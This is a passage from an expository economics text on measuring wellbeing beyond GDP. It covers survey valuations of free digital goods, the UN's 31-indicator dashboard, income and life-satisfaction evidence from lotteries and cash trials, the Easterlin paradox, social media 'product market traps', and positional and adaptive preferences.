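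That is very close to the $100 billion that Google's researchers calculated for household time saved by AI, but the agreement is weak evidence for either figure. Google's researchers assumed how much time AI saves, while Collis and Brynjolfsson asked people how much they would need to be paid to stop using it. People might also use a chatbot for company or entertainment, which adds to surplus without saving time.

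Large surveys of this kind can produce surprisingly high values. In 2017, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors asked Americans, this time without real payments, to choose between keeping a type of online service and giving it up for a year in return for a sum of money. The median value was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps. Each figure makes sense on its own, since losing every search engine would make many jobs very difficult, but adding them can mislead. Someone who lost their maps could look up directions with a search engine, so losing both could be worse than the two separate losses combined.

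How the question is asked also affects the result, because what people can afford limits what they are willing to pay but not the compensation they might demand. In a separate Hoover Institution survey, the amounts people said they would accept to give up various things for a year were at least ten times what they spent on them. People also valued intangible things more than material goods. Some of the gap between the stated amounts and spending is presumably real surplus, and some may come from asking people to price a loss they never expect to suffer.

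GDP-B adds dollars across people, so it has the same problem as the auction in which Clara outbids Dan for the medicine. An equal-weights version would need an estimate of what a dollar is worth to each user.

The method also assumes that people who demand money to give something up are better off having it. Few would dispute this for a map, but someone may want $48 to leave Facebook only because all their friends are still there.

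### The UN's 31 indicators

In 2009, a French commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi urged governments to shift their attention from production to wellbeing. The United Nations took up the idea after its member states asked for a small set of indicators to complement GDP. In May 2026, the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, whose members included Stiglitz, published *Counting What Counts*, which proposes a dashboard of separate figures rather than a single combined score.

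The dashboard has 31 indicators in four groups:

- foundational principles, which are peace, human rights and respect for the planet
- current wellbeing, including health, education, work, security, trust between people and how they rate their own lives
- equity and inclusion, which covers poverty, inequality and gaps between groups
- sustainability and resilience, measured by what a society passes on, such as its buildings, skills, institutions and natural resources

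The last group corrects for the depletion of natural assets, which the other measures largely miss. A country that cuts down its forests can raise GDP, current consumption and even its consumption-equivalent welfare for several years, but the dashboard would show a fall in natural capital at the same time.

Almost half of the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members adopted in 2015, so many countries already collect the data. The expert group asks governments to publish their own versions and use them in planning and budgets. It also wants the UN to publish an annual report covering every country.

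António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said at the launch that the world economy had grown by more than 50% during his time in office, without similar progress in areas such as health, biodiversity and job creation. That comparison is a good reason to measure more than GDP, but it can't show that growth did little for health, which might have been worse without it. The expert group itself gives growth some credit for longer lives and lower infant mortality. In his remarks in Daily Tribune's *Bring the GDP Dashboard’s indicators to life* (2026), Guterres also said that AI could raise growth and productivity while eliminating millions of jobs and creating more sophisticated weapons, so nobody should judge it by its effect on GDP alone.

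Governments have so far responded mainly by starting talks. The UN webpage *Briefs and reports* refers to an intergovernmental process and includes guiding questions for an "elements paper", which in UN negotiations usually outlines what an agreement might contain. In October 2026, the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* still described GDP as the number governments watch most closely.

The proposal has already come up in political arguments. In September, critics in India complained that the government's strong growth figures did not fit with high unemployment and low income per person, and Business Today's *GDP is not enough* presented the UN's indicators as a fuller way to judge progress. An editorial in The Telegraph India argued that a broader assessment would be less flattering to India than its growth rate. It said China does substantially better than India on several poverty,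 health and education indicators, despite serious concerns about political freedom and human rights there.

### One number or many

In the editorial's comparison, China is ahead on some indicators and behind on others. The dashboard does not weight its indicators, so anyone who says China has made more progress overall must decide how much poverty reduction matters compared with political freedom.

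Without weights, one policy is clearly better than another only if it does at least as well on every indicator and better on at least one. This is the Pareto standard applied to indicators instead of people, and it too leaves most real choices undecided, because each option usually does better on some indicators and worse on others. If each of the 31 indicators were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, a policy would have about a one in two billion chance of improving them all. Real indicators often move together, which improves the odds, but a government may still have to choose whether to help hospitals by taking money from schools. It can't maximise a dashboard until it has decided how to make such trade-offs.

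The designers of a single index decide in advance how much each component counts, though often in a way that few readers notice. The Human Development Index converts income, life expectancy and education to scales from zero to one and averages them. The American Economic Association calls indices of this type "mashups", and Jones and Klenow cite the economist Martin Ravallion's criticism that they are arbitrary. The endpoints of the scales act as hidden weights. If the scale for life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years, each extra year adds 1/65 of a point. If it starts at 40 instead, each extra year adds 1/45, so longevity counts 44% more even though its stated weight is the same.

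Jones and Klenow's weights are easier to question because they follow from stated assumptions. Their formula implies that an extra year of life expectancy in the United States is worth about 6% of everyone's annual consumption. Someone who thinks that is too low can change the $6 million figure and recalculate the index. Even if everyone agreed on the formula, a government would still have to decide whose preferences to use.

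Dashboards involve judgements too. The expert group had to decide which 31 indicators to include, and a reader who counts how many have improved gives them all equal weight. A theme with four indicators then matters four times as much as a theme with one. A government can also advertise the indicators that improved and ignore the rest, which is harder with a single index.

The expert group accepts that a long list of indicators is not always the best tool for communicating with the public or for decisions at the top of government, and it recommends developing a few headline ones. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, was part of the group's secretariat and already publishes a single Inclusive Growth Index, which combines economic measures with income distribution, living conditions and environmental sustainability.

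A government could also combine the two approaches by pursuing one index while setting limits on other indicators. For instance, it might aim to raise consumption-equivalent welfare while keeping child poverty and air pollution below agreed limits. In Neth's model, requiring a minimum level of beauty prevented most of the damage from maximising happiness alone. Someone still has to choose the limits, but people who disagree about how many dollars clean air is worth may find it easier to agree on how much pollution is unacceptable.

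One indicator on the UN's dashboard is life satisfaction, for which survey respondents do part of the weighting themselves. They rate how satisfied they are with their life as a single number, and can decide how much their health, income and free time count towards it.

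## Surveys and cash trials: whether more income makes lives better

Asking people to rate their own lives avoids the need to put a dollar value on a forest or a year of health. But their answers depend on which question they are asked and what they compare their lives with.

### Judging a life and feeling good

One kind of survey question asks people to judge their life as a whole. They might rate their satisfaction with life these days from 0 to 10, or place themselves on the Cantril ladder, where the top step is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst. The other kind asks about feelings, such as how happy someone is right now or how often they have felt a particular emotion in the past two weeks.

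Money can affect people's feelings and their satisfaction with life differently. Someone who has just paid off a debt may judge that life is going better and still spend a tense evening with a crying baby. Judging one's life also invites comparison with some standard, and income is an obvious one. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) notes that the ladder question may be more sensitive to wealth and power than the plain satisfaction question. Hedonists have most reason to care about feelings, while desire theorists have more reason to care about satisfaction, since it comes closer to measuring whether people are getting what they want.

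### Each doubling of income

Richer people tend to give higher answers to both kinds of question. The answers rise roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds about the same amount. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) cites a 2008 estimate by Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers that one unit of log income goes with 0.38 standard deviations more life satisfaction, on average across 113 countries. A doubling is 0.69 log units, so it goes with about 0.26 standard deviations. In the 2020 paper's Swedish survey, one standard deviation was 1.93 points, so a doubling corresponds to about half a point on the scale from 0 to 10.

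The table applies these figures to people with different incomes.

| Yearly income | Predicted gain from an extra $10,000 | Extra income needed to gain half a point |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.51 points | $10,000 |
| $40,000 | 0.16 points | $40,000 |
| $160,000 | 0.04 points | $160,000 |

The same $10,000 does more than ten times as much for the poorest person as for the richest. This gives some empirical support to the logarithmic utility used for Clara and Dan in earlier examples. But the pattern comes from comparing different people, and those with higher incomes may also have better health or steadier jobs. Cheerful people may find it easier to earn more.

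A well-known exception to the pattern was emotional wellbeing. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans' emotional wellbeing rose with income but flattened out somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year, although their ratings of their lives kept improving. Newspapers and self-help books simplified this into the claim that money stops buying happiness above a certain income.

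Matthew Killingsworth then collected more than a million reports from Americans about how they felt at that moment. In *Experienced well-being rises with income* (Killingsworth, 2021), reported well-being rises in line with log income, just as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

The two sides reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found a plateau only among the least happy fifth of people. Their happiness rises with income up to about $100,000 and then levels off, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. Among people in the middle of the happiness range, it keeps rising steadily, and among the happiest it rises faster above $100,000.

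Killingsworth and colleagues explain that the 2010 study missed this because of a ceiling effect. Its questions could not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. Once most people in an income group gave the best possible answer, further improvement could show up only among those who were still unhappy. The study had in effect measured how income relates to unhappiness. Deaton took no part in the reanalysis, and the published paper carries a note that readers should not assume he endorses it.

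### Lottery winners and cash payments

A lottery comes close to an experiment on the effects of money, because chance decides who gets it. In 2016, Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after they had won or missed a prize, and 3,362 people responded (69% of the sample). The respondents had won a total of $277 million, and most of the useful information comes from prizes of $100,000 to $800,000. The researchers compared players only with others who had had the same chance of winning each amount, and they published their analysis plan before seeing the answers.

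Each $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on the scale from 0 to 10. Allowing for the margin of error, the effect could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.06 standard deviations. Satisfaction with finances rose by 0.067 standard deviations. The estimates for happiness (0.016) and mental health (0.013) were smaller, and chance could explain them.

The effect of 0.037 comes from a small rise in income, since $100,000 spread over 20 years is only about $6,000 a year. When the researchers converted the prizes into yearly income, one unit of log income raised life satisfaction by 0.38 standard deviations, the same as Stevenson and Wolfers found by comparing people. So the correlation between income and life satisfaction may well be causal. For happiness and mental health, the effect of winning was only about a third of what a comparison of richer and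 poorer Swedes would suggest, so most of that correlation probably has other causes.

The gains did not fade. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.058 standard deviations. This is evidence against the popular belief that lottery winners soon return to their old level of happiness, which comes largely from a 1978 study of 22 winners in Illinois. That study found no significant difference between winners and their neighbours, but its sample was too small to rule out an effect as large as the Swedish one. Swedish winners also spent the money slowly and cut their working hours only a little, contrary to the belief that winners squander it.

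Swedish lottery players are older than the average adult and live in a rich country with generous public services, but studies in poorer countries have mostly found gains too. Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro found that unconditional cash grants raised wellbeing in Kenya in the short run, and other researchers found the same in Malawi, though not in Ecuador. Given the logarithmic pattern, each dollar should bring more benefit in poorer countries. But short-run gains don't show whether the benefit lasts, and a large American trial suggests that it may not.

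OpenResearch, a non-profit linked to Sam Altman, ran that trial. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, report that 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were assigned to the two groups at random. They were aged 21 to 40 when they joined, and their average household income was about $29,900, so the $1,000 payments added about 40%. At least 96% of participants answered the main surveys.

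In the first year, recipients did better than the control group on several measures of wellbeing, but the difference disappeared in the second and third years. The same happened with stress, mental distress and food insecurity, according to an OpenResearch report quoted by Futurism. Recipients spent most of the money on everyday consumption. They also worked one to two hours less a week, mostly to have more leisure, and earned about $1,800 less a year than the control group.

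One possible explanation is that people got used to the money, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. Eva Vivalt, in *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard*, considers this a strong candidate but stresses that the researchers can't be sure, and she lists several other explanations. The first year coincided with the worst of the pandemic, when cash may have helped more than usual. Incomes rose in both groups, so the payments became smaller relative to income. Some recipients left jobs expecting to find another soon, and most people who expect this are wrong. Participants may also have been disappointed that the money didn't change their lives more.

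The trial conflicts less with the Swedish results than it seems to. Over three years, recipients got about $34,000 more than the control group. If the Swedish estimate applied to them, this would raise their life satisfaction by about 0.013 standard deviations, far too little for a trial of 3,000 people to detect. If recipients had responded like people with permanently higher incomes, a 40% rise in income would have added about 0.13 standard deviations, which the trial would probably have detected. The results for the second and third years are therefore evidence against a large gain from a temporary rise in income, but not against a small gain from lasting wealth.

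Measures of life satisfaction may also leave out some of the money's effects. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents in the trial spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. Vivalt notes that the researchers saw nobody refuse the payments. A desire theorist can count the lack of refusals as evidence of a benefit, even though the survey answers returned to their old level.

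### When everyone's income rises

In all of these studies, some people received money while most of those around them did not. A rise in everyone's income could have a different effect if people judge their lives partly by comparison. Suppose a person's life satisfaction includes the term

*a* × ln(own income) − *b* × ln(average income)

If Dan's income doubles and nobody else's changes, his satisfaction rises by 0.69 × *a*. If everybody's income doubles, his satisfaction rises by 0.69 × (*a* − *b*), which is zero if *a* and *b* are equal. Lottery studies and cash trials estimate *a*, but the case for growth as a goal depends on *a* − *b*, as does much of the case for a basic income funded by economic growth.

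Some direct evidence suggests that *b* is above zero. In 2005 the economist Erzo Luttmer matched Americans' survey answers to average earnings in their area. He found that among people with the same income, those whose neighbours earned more reported being less happy. But such a study cannot assign people to neighbourhoods at random, and areas with high earnings may differ in other ways, such as having higher rents. Comparison should matter most for positional goods, such as the best house in the street.

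Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that economic growth brings little or no lasting gain in happiness. His paradox is that richer people and richer countries are happier at any one time, but over the long run countries that grow faster do not seem to get happier faster (Happier Lives Institute, *Will faster economic growth make us happier?*). His main explanation was that people compare themselves with others, whose incomes are also rising, and that their standards rise as they get used to having more.

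Stevenson and Wolfers replied in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that average satisfaction rises with GDP per person between countries about as steeply as satisfaction rises with income within them. If comparison with fellow citizens cancelled out the benefit of income, people in rich countries would be no more satisfied on average than people in poor ones. They also found that satisfaction tended to rise as countries grew richer, and that changes in survey wording had hidden this in some places, notably Japan.

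Easterlin answered the first point with what he called the head-start hypothesis. The countries of north-western Europe that industrialised first also had strong institutions and high levels of education, and were the first to build welfare states. In his view, their people are happy because of job protection and social insurance, and the link with GDP is a historical accident. The hypothesis is hard to test, partly because a richer country can more easily afford a welfare state.

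On the second point, Easterlin's side objects that about ten years of data mostly capture booms and recessions. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers with the economy, so happiness and GDP move together for a while even if growth doesn't raise happiness in the long run. Easterlin and O'Connor therefore compared long-run trends in up to 123 countries. They found no significant relationship between the trends in GDP and happiness, either in developed countries or in 71 less developed ones.

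O'Connor reports that even their largest estimate implies that an extra percentage point of growth a year would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. That much extra growth would make a country 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, and the logarithmic pattern among individuals predicts a gain of only about 0.7 points from this. Taken at face value, their largest estimate therefore exceeds the prediction, and the case for the paradox has to depend on the smaller ones. Finding no significant relationship is also weak evidence for the paradox. Over 20 years, an extra percentage point of annual growth should add only about 0.15 points, and a change in a survey's wording or a political crisis could easily outweigh that.

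Easterlin's side has better evidence from individual countries. In O'Connor's data, Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012. Under the logarithmic pattern, average life satisfaction should have risen by more than a point, but it fell. India also grew quickly, and its life satisfaction stagnated. Satisfaction rose with GDP in South Africa and Russia. O'Connor treats them as likely exceptions because South Africa ended apartheid and Russia abandoned communism. That may be right, but political events could equally have held satisfaction down in Nigeria.

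Easterlin and O'Connor also put 13 formerly communist countries in a separate group, because surveys there began only after the collapse and so recorded a recovery. Including them would strengthen the link between growth and happiness. O'Connor defends the separation on the grounds that, within this group, happiness did not recover faster in the countries that grew faster.

The dispute remains open, but the two sides agree on more than they once did. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) reports that recent *World Happiness Report* data show flat life satisfaction in most developed countries and in fast-growing India and Bangladesh, but not in China or in Central and Eastern Europe. O'Connor accepts that happiness rose over long periods in most of the countries he studied, and asks what caused it. Some of the research he reviews finds that happiness is more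 likely to rise alongside growth where inequality is stable or falling and people's trust in each other does not decline. Easterlin's answer was full employment and a safety net.

Governments pay for those policies out of national income, so the policies are not fully separate from growth. The same problem affects studies that find income makes no further difference in rich countries once health and social support are held constant. If growth funded hospitals that improved health, holding health constant excludes part of growth's benefit.

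### Whether a 7 still means a 7

A flat line on a graph of life satisfaction has two possible explanations. People may get used to better conditions and end up no more satisfied than before. Or they may become more satisfied but grade their lives more strictly because the best life they can imagine has also improved, which is called rescaling. Rescaling is plausible because the scale stops at 10, so reported satisfaction could not have tripled along with American incomes even if people's lives had become three times as good.

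Prati and Senik use an old survey question about the past to estimate how large rescaling could be. In 1959, Americans rated themselves at 6.58 on the Cantril ladder, on average. In 1964 they rated themselves at 6.81 and recalled having been at 5.92 five years earlier. They remembered a clear improvement, even though the ratings given at the time had hardly changed.

Faulty memory explains part of the gap. When Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans to recall how they had rated their lives two weeks before, the answers were 0.12 points too low on average. Correcting for this raises the recalled score for 1959 to 6.04. If rescaling explains the rest of the gap, 6.04 on the 1964 scale means the same as 6.58 on the 1959 scale, so each step had grown by about 9%. The 1964 score of 6.81 would then equal about 7.4 on the old scale.

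Prati and Senik repeat this step for each five-year period up to 2008. By then average satisfaction has reached 17.2 on the 1959 scale, which had only ten steps. That is about 2.5 times its starting level. If they assume that the scale moved upwards without stretching, satisfaction still roughly doubles. GDP per person almost tripled over the same period. On either assumption, the Easterlin paradox disappears for the United States.

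The method's weak point is its assumption that people misremember their satisfaction of five years ago by the same 0.12, on average, as their satisfaction of two weeks ago. Prati and Senik support this with an experiment in which 557 people in Britain recalled their income equally well after one year and after two, but income is easier to remember than satisfaction. Over the whole American series, the recalled scores are about 0.8 points below the original ones. If poor memory accounted for all of that gap, there would be no rescaling to correct for. In earlier work, Prati and Senik (2022) found that people tend to understate their past happiness and overstate how much their lives have improved.

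Prati and Senik do not claim to have shown that rescaling is the right explanation, and say that no study has yet separated it from adaptation. But adaptation alone can lead to odd conclusions. Ukrainians reported about the same life satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, although Russia had invaded in between. Their corrected index shows a substantial fall, which is easier to believe than that the war left Ukrainians' lives no worse. Rescaling could also explain part of the OpenResearch results, if recipients came to expect more of a good life once they had more money.

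One person's 7 may also not mean the same as another's. In a large survey, strict and generous graders should roughly cancel out, unless rich people grade differently from poor people. A lottery or trial reduces this problem because chance spreads strict graders evenly between the groups, although receiving the money could change how people grade.

The steps may not be equal either. If moving from 8 to 9 takes a bigger improvement than moving from 3 to 4, the benefit of extra income falls off less quickly than the logarithmic pattern implies. Experiments suggest that people do tend to divide scales evenly. People asked to attach ages to five labels from "young" to "old" split the lifespan into equal intervals of about 15 years. Lindqvist and colleagues also found that unequal steps could erase the effect of winning on life satisfaction only if the gap between the 0.1st and the 1st percentile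 of satisfaction were more than 100 times as large as the gap between the 10th and the 99.9th.

The surveys are therefore more useful for judging how to share income than how fast to increase it. Suppose $10,000 a year moves from someone with $160,000 to someone with $10,000. Under the logarithmic pattern, the richer person loses about 0.05 points and the poorer one gains 0.51. Average income doesn't change, so the comparison term *b* drops out, and the result holds whether Easterlin or Stevenson and Wolfers are right. It does assume that both people use the scale in the same way and that the transfer doesn't discourage either from working. Doubling everyone's income would add half a point if *b* is zero and nothing if *b* equals *a*, and we can't yet rule out either from the surveys.

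## Choice experiments: when choices do not show what people want

Many economists prefer to judge what benefits people by their choices rather than their survey answers. If someone pays for a product, or demands money to give it up, economists usually infer that it makes them better off. In Marketplace's *New research quantifies why you want to quit social media but can’t* (2023), the economist Leonardo Bursztyn says people usually take this for granted. GDP-B relies on the same inference to value free apps.

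It is often sensible to infer what people want from what they choose. A shopper knows more about her own breakfast than any official does, and she loses out if she buys the wrong bread. But people sometimes choose differently than they had planned, and other people's choices can leave them with worse options. They may also want a thing only because it puts them ahead of someone else, or because a seller or a hard life has shaped what they want.

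### Using an app more than planned

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time socialising with family and friends and watching television alone. They also knew less about the news and became less politically polarised. Their subjective wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, according to *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song.

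After the trial, participants used Facebook less and put a lower price on it. They may have expected to miss it more than they did, or the habit may have weakened. Either way, the price they named at the start may have overstated what Facebook was worth to them.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, run before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for one week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The Instagram result could be due to chance, given how many outcomes the researchers tested. By comparison,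 the average psychological intervention improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

The effects may be small partly because people largely swapped one app for another. Other phone apps took up most of the time they saved on Facebook and all the time they saved on Instagram.

These trials don't prove that the users had chosen badly, because someone may keep Facebook for news of distant relatives even though it makes her anxious. A desire theorist would count getting that news as a benefit. Evidence of a mistake would be stronger if people tried to stop themselves. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song looked for this among about 2,000 American adults, using an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They define addiction as a combination of habit, in which use today increases the desire to use tomorrow,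 and self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

To test for habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. To test for self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits that the phone would enforce. 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end of the experiment, though nobody paid them to. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, and participants would give up $4.20 on average to keep the limits for three weeks.

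The same person opens Instagram at midnight and pays for a tool to block it then, which is a problem for an economist who infers what people want from their choices. Neither choice obviously shows what the person wants, although the one made in advance has some claim to priority because the person made it calmly and with the whole day in view. Platforms that rank posts by engagement have the same problem, since engagement measures only what people do in the moment.

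Using a model fitted to these results, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of the participants' use, or 48 minutes a day. They estimate that this overuse costs each person only $4.62 over three weeks, or less than 30 cents an hour. The hourly cost is low because, in a model of this kind, much of the extra time is nearly worth having even by the person's own earlier judgement. The total cost across the United States is about $20 billion a year. Allcott and colleagues compare this with estimates that each large platform generates between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus. On these figures, self-control problems reduce the benefit of social media by far too little to turn it into a loss.

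### Apps that users would pay to switch off

The surplus estimates may be wrong because they assume that everybody else stays on the platform. UNSW's *how do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) compares social media to a party that people would rather skip but go to because all their friends are going. They would pay something to avoid missing the party, but they might pay more for the host to cancel it.

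Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured both amounts in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. First they asked TikTok or Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. A computer then drew a random offer, and a student could take part only if the offer was at least as high as the amount they had named. They would receive the computer's offer, not their own figure, so asking for too much could only lose them a deal they would have liked.

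Next, the researchers asked how much students would need to be paid to leave if all the other participating students at their university had also been offered money to do so. Finally, they asked students to suppose that one of them, picked at random, could deactivate everyone's account, including their own. The researchers would pay the other students whatever they required, so the person deciding did not have to worry that the others would go uncompensated.

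| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | demands $55 | demands $47 |
| User leaves after others have also received offers | demands $39 | demands $37 |
| Everyone leaves (average user) | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Everyone leaves (average including non-users) | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

The average user demanded money to quit the app alone but would have paid for everyone to quit. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Ordinary consumer surplus gets the sign of the app's benefit wrong in this case. Let *U* be how well off a user is, and *N* how well off the same person would be without the app while others kept it, both in dollars a month relative to a world where nobody has the app. Ordinary surplus is *U − N*, because it compares using the app with going without it while others keep it. The benefit of the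 app's existence is *U*, which is negative here even though *U − N* is positive.

For TikTok, *U* is −$24 and *U − N* is $55, so *N* is −$79. The average user is $24 worse off than if nobody had TikTok, but would be $79 worse off as the one person without it. Staying is therefore sensible, but ordinary surplus counts the $55 people gain by staying as a benefit of TikTok's existence. If being the one person without TikTok were no worse than nobody having it, *N* would be zero and the two measures would agree.

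*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports why users stay on a platform they would like to see gone. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 40% of such TikTok users and 76% of such Instagram users. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, to check that students were not simply hostile to technology companies or to people staring at their phones. Students valued maps less when they considered everyone losing them, but the value remained large and positive.

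The exact amounts are less certain because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The TikTok results are also hard to reconcile, since 60% of users would pay for a month without TikTok on campus but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Some users may have wanted a temporary break from TikTok more than its permanent removal.

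*Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more favourable estimate of social media's value. The researchers surveyed 19,923 people, recruited to represent American internet users, and found that the average user would need to be paid between $78 (for X) and $101 (for Facebook) to give up a platform for a month. They calculate that each platform they studied generates between $53 billion and $215 billion of surplus a year in the United States. They present such estimates as a guide for governments considering bans.

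But a ban removes everyone at once, and Aral and colleagues asked people what they would lose if a platform closed only their account. Bursztyn and colleagues did ask about everyone leaving, but they asked students, and a job-seeker on LinkedIn or a grandmother on Facebook may feel less trapped. The national surplus could therefore be much smaller than the standard estimates, or even negative, but nobody has yet asked a representative sample about everyone leaving.

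The deactivation trials also took people off a platform their friends were still using. The effect on mood might be larger if everyone left together.

### Spending to stay ahead

Other people's consumption can make a person worse off by lowering their rank, as well as by making them fear missing out. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term positional goods for things whose value depends on having more or better than others, such as a prestigious job. He compared competition for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. The economist Robert Frank describes the harm as an externality, because someone who moves up a ranking pushes others down without compensating them.

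In 1995, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with identical prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. *The psychology of inequality* reports that 56% chose $50,000 to be ahead. Another account of the survey questions reports that only 33% did, and 48% when the choice was between $200,000 and $400,000.

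The answers depended heavily on the good. Harvard Magazine reports that 85% of respondents chose the longer holiday even if others had a longer one still. Hemenway's explanation is that rank matters more for things that help people get something else, such as money, than for things they enjoy for their own sake. Attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods in the 1998 paper on the survey, and health and safety were among the least positional in a 2005 follow-up, according to the blog post *Mea Culpa*.

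*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that such answers depend on how the survey is structured, and that people's actual choices show more interest in real income than in rank. This is a fair objection to relying on the 56%, because nobody's salary was at stake, but it is a weaker objection to the contrast between income and holidays, since respondents faced the same kind of question about both.

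Suppose Gita and Hugo are each planning a $10,000 wedding, and each could spend another $10,000. The extra food and music would be worth $2,000 to whoever paid for them. Having the grander wedding would be worth $15,000 to its host, and the embarrassment of having the plainer one would be as bad as losing $15,000. The table compares each outcome with two $10,000 weddings.

| | Hugo spends $10,000 | Hugo spends $20,000 |
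|---|---|---|
| **Gita spends $10,000** | Gita 0, Hugo 0 | Gita −$15,000, Hugo +$7,000 |
| **Gita spends $20,000** | Gita +$7,000, Hugo −$15,000 | Gita −$8,000, Hugo −$8,000 |

Whatever Hugo does, Gita is $7,000 better off if she spends more, and the same is true for him. So both spend $20,000, neither outdoes the other, and each ends up $8,000 worse off than if both had spent less. GDP is $20,000 higher. An economist who looked only at their choices would conclude that each valued the extra spending at more than it cost, which is true of each choice taken alone.

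Frank's remedy resembles a pollution charge. An $8,000 tax on the extra spending would stop both of them, so neither would have to pay it. But a tax office would need to know how much of a couple's spending was for rank and how much was for the music. Some races for position also produce something useful, as when scientists compete to make a discovery first.

Frank and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this argument to the value of a statistical life. A worker may accept a dangerous job for an extra $1,000 a year partly to afford a house in a better school district. If every worker does the same, house prices rise, nobody gets a better school, and they all bear the risk. The extra pay they accept individually then understates what they would pay for a safety rule that applied to everyone.

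In 2005, Francisco Alpizar and colleagues used hypothetical choices to estimate that about 45% of the benefit of a higher income came from having more relative to others. In the notation used earlier for life satisfaction, *b* would be about 45% of *a*, so a general rise in incomes would bring a little over half the benefit of a raise for one person. The estimate has the same weakness as Solnick and Hemenway's, since respondents risked no money. But it falls between the two extremes in the argument over Easterlin's paradox.

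### Wants that circumstances and sellers shape

Gita and Hugo know what they want, but some people's wants have changed because they could not satisfy them. The philosopher Jon Elster calls such preferences adaptive, because people have adjusted them, without noticing, to what they can get. He named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If someone then put a fence around the vine, the fox would be no worse off, judged by his own preferences.

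Amartya Sen cited a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Some 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in rural India, and Sen thought they had come to expect so little that they did not describe their condition as poor health. Someone who does not think of herself as ill will not pay much for a doctor, so her choices would understate how much treatment could help her.

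Changing one's wants to fit one's circumstances is not always bad. A pianist who loses her hearing and takes up painting may end up with a good life. Elster distinguishes deliberate changes like hers from the fox's self-deception. An outsider can also mistake a lack of options for an adapted preference. A girl who leaves school because her family needs her wages may still badly want to stay. One way to tell is to open a free school, pay the family what she would have earned, and see whether she returns.

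In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith similarly argued that the more a rich society produces, the more wants it creates, partly through advertising and partly because people copy their neighbours. He called this the dependence effect. If production creates the wants it satisfies, he thought, those wants cannot show that more production is urgent. He concluded that affluent societies spent too much on private goods and too little on public ones, such as schools and parks.

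Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that Galbraith's conclusion does not follow. He pointed out that very few wants are innate beyond those for things such as food and shelter. People would not want novels if nobody wrote any, but that does not make literature unimportant. Hayek accepted that producers influence what people want, but argued that each producer is only one influence among many and competes with others to persuade the same customers. Galbraith would need to show that producers determine people's wants, which is a much stronger claim.

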